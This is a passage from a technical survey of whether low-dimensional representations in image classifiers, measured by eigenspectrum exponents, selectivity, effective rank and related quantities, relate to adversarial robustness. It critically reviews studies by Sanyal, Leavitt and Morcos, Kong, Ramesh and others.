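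On CIFAR-10, direct PGD attacks damage ResNet-18 more than transferred ones do, as is normal, so its gains of 4.6 and 10.9 points over the ordinary network are the more credible part of the result. Results from a different attack, DeepFool, still give reason for caution. DeepFool repeatedly approximates a network by a linear classifier and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The table gives the average perturbation needed to fool a network on more than 99% of the images, as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length. The networks are probably ResNet-18s, the architecture that Sanyal and colleagues used for two regularised layers.

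| Attack | Ordinary network, direct | One regularised layer, direct | One regularised layer, transfer | Two regularised layers, direct | Two regularised layers, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.075 |
| Iterated FGSM towards the least likely class | 0.024 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.098 | 0.20 |

Regularising two layers makes a network at most about 3.4 times harder to fool. When DeepFool attacked the regularised network directly, it needed perturbations about 11 times as large as for the ordinary network, but perturbations made for the ordinary network fooled the regularised one at less than a third of that size. Regularisation may still improve robustness, but by an unknown amount.

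Sanyal and colleagues found another weakness in their attacks. A regularised network can misclassify an image at one step of an attack, then classify it correctly at a later step. A tester who checks only the final image misses the earlier success. When they counted an attack as successful if any step had fooled the network, accuracy fell much further, and they call attacks with a fixed number of steps "significantly weaker". Robust accuracies measured only at the last step would therefore be too high, even without any masking.

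They also replaced the read-out of trained ResNet-18s with a max-margin classifier, a linear classifier that keeps the classes as far from its boundary as possible, and tested it on the images that had fooled the original network. It labelled 35% to 55% of them correctly with regularised representations, compared with 1% to 4% with ordinary representations and a similar amount of noise. Many of the attacked images had evidently only just crossed the original boundary. However, the attacks targeted the original read-out, so this experiment did not test how the new classifier would perform against attacks designed for it.

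AutoAttack appeared in 2020, the year of the revision, and would be a much better test of the ResNet-50.

### The proposed mechanism

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the robustness to noise cancellation. They measured how far adversarial noise moved the penultimate representation, as a fraction of the representation's length, and found that regularised networks damped the noise more. This measurement has the same weakness as the accuracies, because masked gradients could lead the attack to a poor perturbation that moves the representation less than a better one could.

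They also measured the "layer cushion", the largest number μ for which

$$\mu\,\|W\|_F\,\|x\| \le \|Wx\|$$

for every training image, where W is now a layer's weight matrix and x its input. The cushion is large when the data lie along the directions that the layer amplifies most. It was higher in the regularised networks in most parts of a ResNet-18.

A large cushion protects against random noise, but it is less clear that it protects against an attack. The earlier example on concentrated weights compared two matrices, one with 100 singular values of 1 and the other with four singular values of 5. Suppose the data lie along one of the four directions that the second matrix amplifies.

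| Singular values | Cushion | Stretch of the data | Typical stretch of random noise | Largest stretch of a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four equal to 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The second matrix amplifies the data five times as much as the noise. An attacker who chooses an amplified direction also gets the factor of five, so the larger cushion gives no relative advantage in the worst case. The second matrix is also the kind of concentrated weight matrix that Barsbey and colleagues found to be vulnerable. A matrix's cushion cannot exceed the ratio of its largest singular value to its Frobenius norm, so a very large cushion requires concentrated weights. A modest increase does not require them, and the regularised networks' cushions may have grown because the data became better aligned with existing weights.

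### Other ways to lower the rank

Sanyal and colleagues describe a parallel method, OLÉ, by Lezama and colleagues. Its penalty gives each class its own low-rank subspace within a batch and pushes the subspaces of different classes towards right angles. It replaces the rank with the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, because the rank has no useful gradient. Lezama and colleagues aimed to improve classification and did not test adversarial robustness in their original experiments.

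Gerum and colleagues also used steeper target exponents to lower the effective dimension without imposing a rank, but they too measured the gains in robustness against weak attacks.

### Class selectivity and adversarial attacks

Leavitt and Morcos approached dimension through individual units. For each convolutional filter, they averaged the activation over the image and then over all test images of each class. They defined the class selectivity index as

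$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where μ_max is the average activation for the class that excites the unit most, and μ_−max is the average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the others has an index of 0.8. A unit with the same response to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

The regulariser subtracts a multiple of the mean index from the classification loss:

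$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\mu_{\mathrm{SI}}.$$

In this formula, α is the strength of the regulariser, not the power-law exponent. A positive value encourages selective units, and a negative value encourages units that share information about many classes. The mean weights every convolutional layer equally.

The experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Each setting was run with 20 random seeds, or five for ResNet-50. Under both FGSM and PGD, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy once the perturbations were large enough. With very small perturbations the order was different, because high selectivity lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The pattern was less regular in the two most selective versions of ResNet-20, where this loss of accuracy was severe.

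More selective networks also had a smaller input–output Jacobian, so small pixel changes moved their outputs less. The sensitivity of their units to pixel changes varied more across images, with a given unit reacting in some images and hardly at all in others. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that attacks exploit the more consistent responses of units in less selective networks.

The effect was the opposite for ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%. It helped with all 15 types of corruption in ResNet-18, 14 of 15 in ResNet-50, and 14 of 19 in the CIFAR-10 network. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

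Training for each kind of robustness shifted selectivity in the matching direction. Adversarial training with PGD made the units that stayed active more selective, and more attack steps strengthened the effect. It also left more units permanently inactive, and the comparison has to exclude these units because their selectivity index is 0. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image and improves accuracy on corrupted images, made units less selective.

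### How strong these attacks were

The PGD attack had an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, twice the usual bound on CIFAR-10, but its step size was only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reaching the bound would take about 628 steps. Leavitt and Morcos state a step count only for their analysis of dimension, where they used 40 steps. That many steps can move a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255. Unless the robustness tests ran for hundreds of steps, they measured resistance to very small changes, well below the 16/255 bound.

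FGSM does not have this limitation because it uses its whole budget in a single step, and the networks ranked in the same order under it. But FGSM is a weak attack, so neither test establishes how much accuracy a selective network would keep against a strong attack at 16/255.

To check for gradient masking, they computed perturbations on networks with no selectivity regulariser and applied them to the regularised ones. Under strong perturbations, highly selective networks again did better than less selective ones. They conclude, with appropriate caution, that masking does not fully explain the result. Strongly regularised networks may use different features from the source network, which alone would weaken the transfer. But networks with reduced selectivity also differ from the source network, and they did not gain the same protection. A gradient-free attack would distinguish these explanations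 more clearly.

### Dimension as a measured quantity

For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance and divided by the total number of dimensions. More selective networks had lower-dimensional representations in roughly the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and throughout ResNet-20. Thresholds of 90% and 99% gave similar results, as did an estimate of intrinsic dimension based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. This estimate can detect a curved surface that principal components would count as higher-dimensional.

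They then subtracted the activations for perturbed images from those for the originals and counted the components of the difference. In early layers, PGD produced changes that spread over more directions than ordinary corruptions did, and the spread was widest in the least selective networks. They take this as a reason such networks are vulnerable. But the component count does not depend on the size of a change, so a widely spread change need not be large, and a harmful change could lie along a single direction.

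What each team changed directly limits what its results can establish about dimension.

| Study | Changed directly | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Variance outside a low-rank subspace, and the length of activation vectors, in one or two late layers | Robust accuracy, damping of noise, layer cushion |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Class selectivity in all convolutional layers | Robust accuracy, Jacobian, effective dimension |

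The experiment with the low-rank regulariser is more relevant because it intervenes on the spectrum, but the regulariser also changes the scale of the activations. Pulling every vector towards length 1 could affect how confident the network is and therefore how large its gradients are. Training a network with L_N alone would isolate this effect, which the bottleneck network does not do because it has no norm constraint.

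In the selectivity experiment, selectivity might make a network robust by shrinking its Jacobian, while lowering the dimension of its early layers only as a side effect. The association in ResNet-18 was confined to early layers, whereas the low-rank regulariser acted on late ones, so the studies do not corroborate each other about any particular layer.

Selectivity and dimension can also vary independently. In a layer of 200 units where each unit outputs 1 for its own class and 0 for the other 199, every unit has the maximum selectivity of 1, yet the participation ratio is 199, the highest possible for 200 class means. Adding 1 to every activation lowers each unit's selectivity to 1/3 but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the dimension stays at 199. The link in trained networks is therefore an empirical finding about how they learn. Leavitt and Morcos leave open whether, conversely,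 enforcing low dimension makes units more selective.

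## How dimension differs between robust and non-robust networks

The experiments so far changed a network's spectrum or weights and then attacked the network. The reverse approach is to compare the spectra of networks already made robust by adversarial training with those of ordinary networks. Adversarial training lowered the effective dimension of the convolutional layers in ImageNet ResNets, but it raised a different measure of dimension about twelvefold in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Differences in layer and measure may explain much of this disagreement, but neither of two simple ways to reconcile the results fits all the data.

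### Paired ResNets on ImageNet

The most detailed comparison is in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022), the source of the macaque exponent mentioned earlier. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with adversarially trained versions of each. The robust ResNet-50 was trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 3, about the length of a 2/255 shift in every colour value. The robust ResNet-18 was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to only 0.5/255, an eighth of the 4/255 usual on ImageNet.

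Kong and colleagues passed 2,816 ImageNet photographs through each network, computed the eigenspectrum of several layers, and fitted the exponent to the 10th to 999th eigenvalues. They repeated this with three random sets of photographs and got almost the same results. Across the layers, the robust networks had larger exponents than the ordinary ones, and so a lower effective dimension. The differences were small, and even the robust networks had exponents far below 1. Fitting the exponent to the first 1,000 eigenvalues put the networks in the same order, so the result does not depend on leaving out the nine largest.

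They also tested whether image resolution mattered, because shrinking a photograph removes fine detail and should make a spectrum steeper. They used greyscale photographs of between 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 pixels, and 166 randomly chosen units to match the number of macaque neurons. Exponents fell as resolution rose, but the robust networks still had the larger exponents. An exponent therefore depends on the images as well as the network, so comparing two networks requires measuring both on the same images.

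Kong and colleagues suggest that robust networks have steeper spectra because they respond less to fine detail. In the visual cortex, the leading components of the spectrum carry coarse features and the later ones carry finer features, so a network that responds less to fine detail would have less variance in its later components. To test this, they showed the networks patches with stripes of different widths and recorded which width excited each unit most. Many units in every network preferred the finest stripes, but fewer did so in the robust networks. They also scored how well each network's preferences matched those of macaque neurons, with 1 being a perfect match. The score rose from 0.763 in the non-robust ResNet-50 to 0.817 in the robust one. For the ResNet-18 it rose only from 0.771 to 0.790, a change smaller than the spread between repeated samples of units.

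### Pairs and pools

The relationship nearly disappears when many architectures are pooled. Kong and colleagues collected 40 ImageNet networks, 26 with ordinary training and 14 with some form of robust training. They measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD, averaged over three small budgets: an ℓ∞ size of 1/1020 (a sixteenth of the usual 4/255), an ℓ2 length of 0.15 and an ℓ1 size (the sum of the absolute changes) of 40. They kept the budgets small because larger perturbations would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy and left little variation to explain.

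Each network contributed one exponent, taken from the layer whose activations best predicted the responses of macaque neurons in a linear regression. The regression selects the layer but plays no part in computing the exponent. The table shows how robust accuracy correlated with the exponent and with two other quantities under two regression methods.

| Quantity correlated with robust accuracy | Partial least squares | Ridge regression |
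|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent | 0.362 (p = 0.022) | 0.159 (p = 0.327) |
| Match to macaque stripe preferences | 0.544 (p < 0.001) | 0.624 (p < 0.001) |
| Accuracy in predicting macaque responses | 0.772 (p < 0.001) | 0.696 (p < 0.001) |

A correlation of 0.362 means the exponent accounts for about 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. With ridge regression, the figure is about 2.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero with 40 networks. The p-value of 0.022 for the 0.362 correlation is probably too low, because the networks include several variants of the same architectures and are not independent. The other two correlations persist under both methods, so a preference for coarse patterns is a better guide to robustness than the exponent.

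After the change of regression method, robustly trained networks still generally had a higher exponent than ordinary networks of the same architecture. An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose three architectures have exponents of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with ordinary training, and robust training adds 0.05 to each while raising robust accuracy from 5% to 50%. The exponent rises for every architecture, but its correlation with robust accuracy across all six networks is only 0.15. The differences between architectures are unrelated to robustness here, and they are much larger than the effect of training.

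The paired comparison better shows what robust training does to a given network. The pooled comparison shows that one cannot use spectra to rank unfamiliar networks by robustness. Neither establishes that the spectrum causes robustness, because robust training also changes many other properties of a network, including how much it relies on fine detail.

### The last hidden layer on CIFAR-10

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, report a change in the opposite direction. The paper is mainly about choosing a small set of training images that gives a robust classifier, but it also compares the penultimate layers of an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its measure, κ, is the smallest number of principal components that explain 95% of the variance in the layer's 512 activations. κ was 12 for the ordinary network and 143 for the one trained against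 PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both networks appear to have been trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the accompanying plots. Each value comes from a single network and has no error bars.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training uses more dimensions to learn features, and that robust networks use more of their "parameter space". The second conclusion does not follow, because κ counts the directions in which activations vary, not parameters. The robust and non-robust networks have the same number of parameters.

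The low value for the ordinary network is easier to explain than the high value for the robust one. The ordinary network's ten classes probably form tight clusters, as in the ordinary networks of Sanyal and colleagues, and the centres of ten clusters differ in at most nine dimensions. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a more extreme case, in which the penultimate layer of a network that separates two CIFAR-10 classes had rank 2 after training by gradient descent with momentum. Batch normalisation or a different optimiser raised the rank, but it stayed far below the layer's width. The paper connects low rank with a small margin in the penultimate layer, which means that a small change in the activations can change the network's answer. On that view, a robust network should have more dimensions, as Ramesh and colleagues found.

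The larger κ may simply arise because adversarially trained networks fit their data less well, leaving images of the same class more scattered. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Ye and colleagues, for example, classifies only 82.74% of unperturbed test images correctly. In the plots by Ramesh and colleagues, the class clusters of the adversarially trained network are also much less distinct. If this scatter explains the larger κ, an ordinary network whose training was stopped early, at a similar accuracy, should also have a large κ without being robust. Measuring κ in such a network would be an easy way to test this.

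The jump in κ from 12 to 143 also exaggerates how much variance must have moved. Suppose that nine equal directions carry the differences between classes and that the other 503 share the remaining variance equally. Increasing the share held by those 503 directions from 5.0% to 6.8% raises κ from 12 to 143, but raises the participation ratio only from about 10.0 to 10.4. Real spectra are not flat beyond the ninth component, so the true shift was probably larger, but κ alone is not enough to show that the robust network's variance was spread much more widely.

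Other results suggest that robust networks learn features with fewer dimensions. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) describes training a network against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the features of perturbed images from those of unperturbed ones. A ResNet-18 trained this way learned a much sparser and lower-dimensional representation than networks with ordinary training, adversarial training or TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on perturbed and unperturbed images. A network can therefore be robust without having more dimensions in its learned features, whatever effect standard adversarial training has on them.

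*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by uniformity, which measures how evenly representations spread over a sphere once scaled to length 1. Adversarial training reduced uniformity and brought the representations of perturbed and unperturbed images closer together. Uniformity depends mostly on how far apart typical pairs of images are, whereas κ depends heavily on many minor directions. A network could therefore lower uniformity and raise κ by moving its class clusters closer together while leaving more scatter within each.

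### Removing the minor components

If the last layer of a robust network varies in many directions, the next issue is whether the classifier needs them. Huang and colleagues tested this with WideResNet-28-10 networks that adversarial training had made robust on CIFAR-10. The test works as follows:

1. Pass unperturbed images through the network and compute the principal components of the representations.
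2. Project each representation onto the K leading components and discard the rest.
3. Give the projected representation to the existing read-out and measure accuracy.
4. Repeat with the representations of adversarial images, keeping the components from the unperturbed ones.

Accuracy on unperturbed images recovered gradually as K increased. Robust accuracy rose at first and then fell, so the complete representation did worse under attack than a version with only the leading components. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations rely disproportionately on the minor components. The earlier example with 101 activations worked the same way.

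They report the smallest K that recovers 99% of the original accuracy on unperturbed images, and the K that gives the highest robust accuracy. Some of the networks were trained on extra images from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. Others were trained with an alignment loss that pulled their representations towards the diffusion model's internal ones.

| Training | K for 99% of ordinary accuracy | K with the highest robust accuracy |
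|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With synthetic images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Nine is also the number of dimensions that ten class means can span. For plain adversarial training, the best projection may therefore keep little more than the differences between classes. This casts doubt on the idea that a robust classifier needs the many directions that κ counts. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 needed 143 components to capture 95% of the variance, but a WideResNet with similar training needed only 14 to recover nearly all of its accuracy. The architectures differ, so applying both measurements to one network would be more conclusive.

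The table does not support a rule that fewer dimensions are better, either, because the more robust networks in it can use more or fewer components, depending on how they became robust. Alignment and synthetic images both improve robustness under AutoAttack at 8/255. Alignment raised the robust accuracy of a slightly deeper WideResNet from 55.27% to 57.71%, and in the table it increases both values of K. Synthetic images brought a WideResNet-28-10 to 67.31%, while in the table they reduce the first K from 14 to 11 and raise the second from 9 to 11. The table includes no ordinary network, so it cannot show how adversarial training itself changed either value.

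It is also unclear how much projection would help against an attacker who knows about it. Huang and colleagues describe projecting the representations of adversarial images, but they do not describe recomputing the attack for each K. An informed attacker could concentrate on the remaining components, and an adapted attack did lower the robust accuracy of MeanSparse.

In *GRAPE*, Ye and colleagues use effective rank to decide where to grow a network during robust training. They compute the effective rank of each residual block's output on adversarial images, using singular values, and divide it by the number of hidden channels in the block. The block with the highest ratio receives new channels. Networks grown this way reached 56.94% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 56.52% when blocks were grown in a fixed order, and had about 21% fewer parameters. This is modest evidence that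 effective rank helps to decide where to add capacity. The paper reports no effective ranks for the trained networks, robust or otherwise, so it provides no evidence about whether robustness raises or lowers effective rank.

### Networks trained layer by layer

Two studies from the same research group compare the layers of networks that learn one layer at a time from local error signals, and neither uses adversarial training in its main comparison. The older study, *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020), trained networks with eight hidden layers of 200 units each on MNIST. Each layer had its own fixed, random read-out, which made it possible to measure accuracy at every depth.

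They fitted the exponent to only the first ten eigenvalues, because these accounted for more than 95% of the variance and the spectrum dropped sharply at about the tenth. The exponent was below 1 in the first layer and grew with depth. Accuracy on unperturbed digits peaked at the second layer and then declined very slightly, so the steeper spectra in later layers did not improve it further.

The relationship between the exponent and accuracy differed between random noise and FGSM:

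- **Gaussian noise.** In the first three layers, stronger noise lowered accuracy and the exponent together, along an almost perfectly straight line. Once the exponent was above about 1, in deeper layers, it became stable and the straight-line relationship disappeared. These deeper layers also kept more of their accuracy.
- **FGSM.** The first few layers failed badly or completely, while the deepest kept some accuracy and a fairly high exponent. The relationship was not monotonic. As the attack grew stronger, the exponent rose to a peak and then fell, although accuracy kept falling.

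These curves do not compare robust networks with fragile ones. Jiang and colleagues computed each exponent from the perturbed inputs themselves, so the noise affects both axes. For a linear layer with weights W, independent noise of variance ε² changes the covariance of the activations from WΣWᵀ to

$$W\left(\Sigma + \varepsilon^2 I\right)W^\top.$$

The noise adds the same variance to every input direction, which usually flattens the spectrum, and it also makes the digits harder to classify. Because the same noise causes both effects, the nearly straight line between them is weak evidence that a steep spectrum protects a network. FGSM perturbations depend on the image and point towards a wrong answer, so they can add variance to a few directions and make the spectrum steeper at first, which may explain the peak.

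Differences in input scale could explain part of the apparent robustness of deep layers. Jiang and colleagues perturbed the immediate input of each layer, which is the image for the first layer and a vector of hidden activations for the others. If a deeper layer receives larger activations, the same ε is a smaller relative change.

In the newer study, Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by perturbing the image itself. Accuracy fell more slowly at the deeper layers of their networks than at the earlier ones under both Gaussian noise and FGSM. The deeper layers were also lower-dimensional, as measured by the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Ren and colleagues did not plot accuracy against the exponent as the perturbation grew.

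In the ordinary end-to-end network that Ren and colleagues used for comparison, the exponent of the leading part of the spectrum increased from layer to layer, much as it did in the 2020 networks. This steep initial decay evidently did not make the network robust. If the spectrum matters here, the network is more likely vulnerable because the tail decays more slowly.

### Early layers and the last layer

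Robust training may lower dimension in early layers and raise it in the last one, which would reconcile the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results. This could happen if early layers learned to discard fine detail that an attacker could exploit, while the last layer kept a richer set of features for separating the classes. The table compares this idea with the evidence.

| Source | Network and layer | Measure | Dimension in the more robust network | Consistent with the idea |
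|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | ImageNet ResNets, early and middle layers | Exponent | Lower | Yes |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18, early layers | Component count | Lower | Yes |
| Ramesh and colleagues | ResNet-18, penultimate layer | Components for 95% | Higher | Yes |
| Leavitt and Morcos | CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, all layers | Component count | Lower | Only in early layers |
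| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network, input to the read-out | Uniformity | Lower | No |
| *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* | ResNet-18, learned features | Two measures of dimension | Lower | No |
| Sanyal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, penultimate layer | Variance beyond the tenth component | Lower | No |

The evidence for the first half of the idea is fairly consistent, although Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity experiment used a regulariser instead of adversarial training. The evidence for the second half comes almost entirely from one pair of networks. The ResNet-20 results and three studies of late representations count against it, though uniformity is only loosely related to the eigenspectrum and the low-rank regulariser acted on the spectrum directly. The last layer could still gain dimensions under standard adversarial training but not under other methods.

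None of these studies follows one measure from the first layer to the last in both an ordinary network and its adversarially trained counterpart. Kong and colleagues used 999 eigenvalues for their fits, but a ResNet-18's penultimate layer has only 512 units and so cannot have that many. Ramesh and colleagues do not report κ for any earlier layer. The full comparison would require little more than the networks that both teams already had.

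The results might not conflict even if both teams had examined the same layer, because an exponent fitted from the tenth eigenvalue onward does not depend on how much variance the tail holds relative to the first nine. For example, two layers of 512 units could each have nine leading eigenvalues equal to 1.

| Eigenvalues from n = 10 onwards | Exponent of the tail | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|
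| 0.003 × (10/n)^0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.3 × (10/n) | 1 | 361 |

The second layer has the steeper tail, so it would count as lower-dimensional in the ImageNet study. But it needs 40 times as many components to explain 95% of the variance, because its tail starts from a much higher level. Adversarial training could therefore raise both the exponent and κ. This explanation doesn't require early and late layers to differ, and fitting an exponent to the spectra behind the values of 12 and 143 would be enough to test it.

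### Approaching 1/n from opposite sides

The other way to reconcile the results is to keep 1/n as the ideal spectrum. If ordinary MNIST networks have spectra steeper than 1/n and ordinary ImageNet networks have flatter ones, robustness should come with a higher effective dimension on MNIST and a lower one on ImageNet. This would explain why Nassar and colleagues improved a one-layer network by flattening its spectrum, while the adversarially trained networks of Kong and colleagues had steeper spectra than ordinary ones. Kong and colleagues cite the MNIST result as encouragement to push exponents closer to 1.

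Those two results are the best evidence for the idea, but they match it only in direction. The exponents of the robust ImageNet networks moved towards 1 but remained far below it, so they do not show that robustness peaks there. Other MNIST experiments contradict the prediction. In the one-layer networks of Gerum and colleagues, robustness kept rising as the target exponent increased beyond 1. The more robust networks of Ren and colleagues had steeper tails than the ordinary one, which contradicts the prediction if ordinary MNIST networks are already too steep. In the 2020 locally trained networks, the deepest layers had the largest exponents and withstood noise and FGSM best.

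The CIFAR-10 results fit no better. Gerum and colleagues found that the most robust convolutional networks had an exponent of about 3, well above 1. Schaeffer and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network already had an exponent of 1.03, but some versions with exponents below 1 withstood PGD better than others with larger exponents. The twelvefold rise in κ cannot resolve this, because a component count does not show whether a spectrum decays faster or slower than 1/n.

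The premise that ImageNet networks start out flatter is also uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues found exponents above 1 in all eleven ordinary ImageNet networks they examined, whereas Kong and colleagues found exponents well below 1. The first team measured only the penultimate layer and ended its fit at the 100th eigenvalue instead of the 999th. Whether an ImageNet network's exponent is above or below 1 therefore seems to depend on which layer and eigenvalues are measured, not only on the dataset.

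The choice of eigenvalues can change the fitted exponent. In trained CIFAR-10 networks, the leading eigenvalues carry the ten class means, so *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits its exponents to the 11th to 200th eigenvalues in every layer and treats only comparisons within that range as meaningful. Jiang and colleagues used the part of the spectrum that this fit leaves out. The broken power law that Pospisil and Pillow proposed for the mouse cortex would look flatter than 1/n in a fit to the first ten eigenvalues and steeper than 1/n in a fit to the rest.

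## Results about other quantities called dimension

Several papers report that networks with a lower "dimension" are more robust. Some measure a property of the network's weights, some describe the set of images that a network assigns to a class, and some change the images themselves. None of them measures the spread of a layer's activations. Most of the results link low dimension to robustness, but they provide little evidence about the eigenspectrum, because each of these quantities can be low while the representation is high-dimensional.

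| Quantity | What it is computed from |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension of a representation | Covariance of a layer's activations over a dataset |
| Effective dimensionality of the Hessian | Curvature of the loss as the weights change |
| Dimension of a perceptual manifold | Covariance of synthetic images that a network confidently assigns to one class |
| Input dimension | Number of colour values in an image |
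| Image rank | Singular values of a single image |
| Dimension of a projected input | Number of principal components of the pixels that reach the network |

### Curvature in parameter space

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use "effective dimensionality" for a property of a network's trained weights. It is based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves when the weights move in one particular direction. The effective dimensionality is

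$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z},$$

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below z adds almost nothing. With z = 1, the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.5 + 0.01, or about 2.4. The result is roughly the number of weight directions that the data have determined. Unlike the participation ratio, it depends on scale, and multiplying all four eigenvalues by ten raises it to about 3.0.

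Khachaturov and Mullins computed this number on test data for ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 networks trained on ImageNet, and for five families of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and also added Gaussian noise. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy, so a network that falls from 90% to 45% scores the same as one that falls from 60% to 30%.

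Networks with a lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy, and the relationship was reportedly near-linear. The main exceptions were ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets. Network size may explain part of the pattern, because larger networks tended to have a lower effective dimensionality and, within a family, to be somewhat more robust.

The AutoAttack results are also hard to compare with ordinary robust accuracies, because an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would score 50%. AutoAttack tries only to change the top answer, so after a successful attack the right class can easily be in second place and still count as correct.

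Another experiment compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks. In nearly all cases, the ordinary version had the highest effective dimensionality. The table shows the average reduction with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training.

| Network | With weight perturbation | With weight perturbation and extra data |
|---|---|---|
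| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WideResNet-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| WideResNet-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

After Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, mainly poorly trained networks, effective dimensionality accounted for at least 73% of the variation in relative accuracy under attack within each architecture. Relative accuracy was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each decrease of 10 in effective dimensionality. They caution that the correlation does not establish a cause. The training method may also directly produce some of the reduction in the table, because perturbing the weights favours solutions where the loss is flat, and a flat loss has small Hessian eigenvalues.

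The effective dimensionality may carry little information about a representation. For example, suppose a layer has 100 units, and each outputs 1 or −1 independently with equal probability. The participation ratio is then 100, the highest possible. Suppose also that the correct class depends only on the sign of the first unit, and that the read-out puts all its weight on that unit and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. Under the cross-entropy loss, the Hessian for the read-out's weights has 100 eigenvalues of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. With z = 1, the effective dimensionality is about 0.98.

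Doubling the read-out's one non-zero weight lowers the effective dimensionality to about 0.01, because the network becomes more confident. The representation and every decision stay the same, and an attacker has to move the first activation as far as before to change the answer. The effective dimensionality can therefore be low even when the representation is as spread out as possible, and lowering it does not necessarily make a network more robust.

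### Regions of input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For images with D colour values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \left\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\right\},$$

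where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. Most of these images look nothing like the class to a person. To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class.
3. Clip any colour value that has left the allowed range.
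4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 0.9, then keep the image.

They then compute the participation ratio from the covariance matrix of the sampled images. The formula is the same as for representations, but the eigenvalues here describe variation in pixels rather than activations.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network would accept as cats exponentially many images that no person would.

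#### Why a larger region should be closer

Their explanation of adversarial perturbations is geometric. If we pick two points at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images, each coordinate of each point has variance 1/12. The squared difference therefore averages 1/6 per coordinate, and the squared distance between the points averages D/6, which is 512 for CIFAR-10.

Now replace one of the points with a flat region that extends far enough in d directions. The other point can reach the region without moving in any of those d directions, so only the remaining D − d contribute to the distance. For an ellipsoid of limited size, Salvatore and colleagues derive

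$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The second term is the extra distance to an ellipsoid that does not extend far enough. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

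This supports the direction of the argument but not the size of the effect. A standard attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, so even the closest ellipsoids in the simulation were usually much too far away for it to reach.

#### The relationship with robust accuracy

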